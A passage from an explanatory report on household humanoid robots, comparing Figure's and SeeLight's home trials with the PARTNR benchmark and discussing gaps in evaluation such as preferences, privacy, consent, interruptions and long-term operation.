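People still helped a little, arranging the objects before each attempt and, in a video of the toy task, handing the robot the basket. 智东西's *Figure新模型来了，零样本走进30个陌生家庭干家务，验证人机转换Scaling Law* (2026) describes how the robot misses the last object, changes its angle and tries again. PARTNR's planners struggled with this kind of recovery in 2024. The robot was less impressive at folding towels, taking more than five minutes to fold four.

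Figure ran this trial itself, and 极客公园's *Figure AI 宣称找到了机器人版 scaling law，同行却说它其实根本不会泛化* (2026) reported that others in the industry dispute that the robot's skills carry over to new settings. The 56 percent isn't comparable to PARTNR's 57 percent with learned skills, because Figure's robot did three familiar chores alone, while PARTNR's agents had to interpret many different instructions and divide the work.

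Two robots can also share a home without cooperating much. Shen and Du (2026), in *China’s first general-purpose humanoid robot undergoes real-home trials*, describe two SeeLight S1 robots working in a model apartment in Wuhan. One prepared breakfast, cleared the table and loaded the dishwasher, while the other folded clothes from the dryer and put them in a wardrobe. These chores hardly affect each other. The robots had also trained in the apartment for just under a month.

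Shen and Du give no success rate for the robots, but they mention complaints from people who tried robot housekeeping. Tidying four books could take more than five minutes, folding one garment often took more than ten, and the robot sometimes spilled water when it reached for a mug. At that speed, even perfect coordination might not save a household any time.

Companies have also begun to offer humanoids as cleaners. Frandino (2026), in *Can a humanoid robot clean your house?*, reports on a San Francisco company betting on such a service, and Euronews' *Would you let a humanoid robot clean your home* (2026) gives a price of €26 an hour. The price doesn't show how often the robot finishes the job or how much human help it needs.

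No published trial appears to have measured how well two robots, or a robot and a resident, share chores in an ordinary home. The three-month InteractGen trial came close, but its tasks were mostly office errands. Researchers could adapt PARTNR's human trial by having residents do the same chores alone and with a robot, then comparing the time and work involved. They would also need to count any work by remote operators, which may take as much time as the robot saves the resident.

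### What the scores leave out

A robot can meet every sub-goal and still annoy the people it works for. If an instruction mentions "the shelf" and the room has two, PARTNR's scoring program should accept either, but a family may keep its cups on only one of them. People also have different standards for housework. Live Science's *'Maybe robots can maintain houseplants'* quotes a reader who, when asked about humanoids doing housework, replied, "I doubt my wife would approve of the job the robot did". A test could include such preferences by letting the robot watch a household and then scoring whether it puts things where that household keeps them.

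Simulated homes also avoid questions of privacy. A real robot would need something like a camera worn by its partner, or cameras throughout the house, to get the shared view that PARTNR usually gives the simulated one. Szlatincsán and colleagues' basic setting leaves out that view, which makes it more realistic as well as harder.

Collecting training data in homes also raises questions about consent. Figure's *Project Go-Big* announces a partnership with Brookfield, which owns more than 100,000 homes, to help build a large training dataset for humanoids. A landlord's agreement doesn't settle whether tenants and their guests consent to being recorded. Consent can change during a chore, for instance if someone asks the robot to stay out of a bedroom. A fair test would count staying out as correct behaviour, even if the robot leaves a cup there unwashed.

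Interruptions are normal at home, but PARTNR includes nobody outside the team who could interrupt a task. If a child took a ball back out of the toy box, the attempt would fail the final check, even though letting the child play might be the sensible response. HRIBench and *MAGMA-Bench* do test interruptions, and the robots often handled them badly.

These tests end after one job, while housework continues for years. Suppose a robot moves 40 objects a day and puts 98 percent of them in the right place. It would still misplace five or six a week, and the household would have to find them. A robot that works in the same home every day also needs to remember where things belong, notice what people have moved overnight and return to jobs it left unfinished. To test this, researchers could run a week of chores in the same simulated house without resetting it, so that a cup lost on Monday is still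 missing on Tuesday.
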